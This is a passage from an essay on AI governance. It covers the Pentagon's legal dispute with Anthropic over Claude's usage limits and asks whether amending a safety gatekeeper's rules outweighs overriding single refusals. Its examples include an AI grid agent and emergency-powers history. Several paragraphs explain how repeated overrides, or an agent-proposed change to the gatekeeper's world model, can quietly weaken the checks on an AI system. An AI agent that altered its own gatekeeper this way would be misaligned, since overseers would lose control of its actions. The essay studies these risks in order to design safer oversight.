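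Common Dreams reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department was asking only to use the model for lawful purposes. On that view, existing law already covered Anthropic's concerns, and a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful military operation.

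President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. In March, Hegseth formally labelled it a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its products removed within 180 days. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one version of the label, finding that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the contract authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why.

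The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

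Neither Anthropic nor the department could decide alone what Claude would do for the military. The department couldn't remove a safeguard that Anthropic had trained into the model, and Anthropic couldn't make the department keep using the model. The department's strongest power was to stop using Claude, which it did. That option would be much weaker for a city that depends on a single gatekeeper.

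If Claude's limits had been a published specification with machine-checked proofs, the department could have confirmed exactly what Claude would refuse and noticed any later change. That might have eased its fear of hidden manipulation, but it would not have settled who should write the specification. A verifier also can't check "any lawful use" until somebody decides what is lawful.

The department wanted the limits removed from the contract altogether, not just an exception for one refused action in a crisis. So in the terms used for the valley, this was a dispute over amendment.

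### Is amendment the greater power?

The power to amend the rules may be greater than the power to override, because an amendment affects every later action. Suppose the valley's panel raises the permitted risk per action from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. The agent takes 8,640 actions in 30 days, so the limit on that month's blackout risk rises by 8.6 percentage points. An override that releases the storm reconnection, with its risk bound of one in 2,000, raises the limit by 0.05 points. The seemingly small amendment therefore permits as much extra risk that month as about 173 such overrides.

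Ammann argues in ARIA's second thesis that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. She asks how these can be chosen in a way that is legitimate to the people affected.

Political history also suggests that amendments last longer. French officials gained extra powers under a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. *Permanent Emergency* describes how, when the emergency was about to expire in 2017, parliament made several of these powers permanent, including the power to restrict people's movement without a warrant. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and passed a new constitution the next year without needing an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid slide towards autocracy from 2010. It also describes how India's government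 combined emergency measures with a constitutional change in 2018–2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

The French case shows a gap in Ackerman's escalator. If renewing an emergency takes 80% of the votes but passing an ordinary law takes 51%, a government will write the emergency powers into ordinary law. A gatekeeper would have the same gap if two people had to sign each override but one engineer could edit the line rating. An amendment that loosens the gatekeeper's rules should therefore need at least as much agreement as the overrides it would replace.

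However, amendment is not always the greater power. The first exception is when a single action can do irreversible damage. A bad amendment does its harm through later actions, so reviewers may catch it before then, and engineers can test it by replaying old refusals. They can't test the release of a pathogen this way. For such systems, the power to allow one refused action is at least as dangerous as the power to change the limits.

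Frequent overrides can also amount to amending the gatekeeper. An operator who releases every reconnection up to 460 megawatts has in effect raised the line's rating, without the checks that a formal amendment would get. A single override could also amend the gatekeeper directly. If the agent proposes a change to the gatekeeper's own world model, the gatekeeper blocks it, and an operator releases it, that one override can affect every later decision. Designers should prevent overrides from changing the world model, the specification, the proof checker or the list of key holders.

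With that protection in place, the remaining difference strongly favours the claim. An amendment can widen the override, abolish it or give it to somebody else, but an override can't change who may amend. Schmitt himself had drawn a similar distinction in *Dictatorship* (1921), between a dictator who suspends a constitution to rescue it and one who uses the crisis to create a new one. Germany's present constitution guards against the latter. If war prevents parliament from meeting, a joint committee can take its place but may not amend the constitution. The valley could adopt a similar rule, so that any amendment made during an emergency would lapse when the emergency ended, as the wind assumption lapsed with its reading.

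Whoever controls amendments still needs rules for changing the amendment process. Tegmark and Omohundro would impose these through further meta-contracts, the highest of which might encode basic human values. At some level, though, either nobody can change the rules, even if they prove mistaken, or some group of people can.
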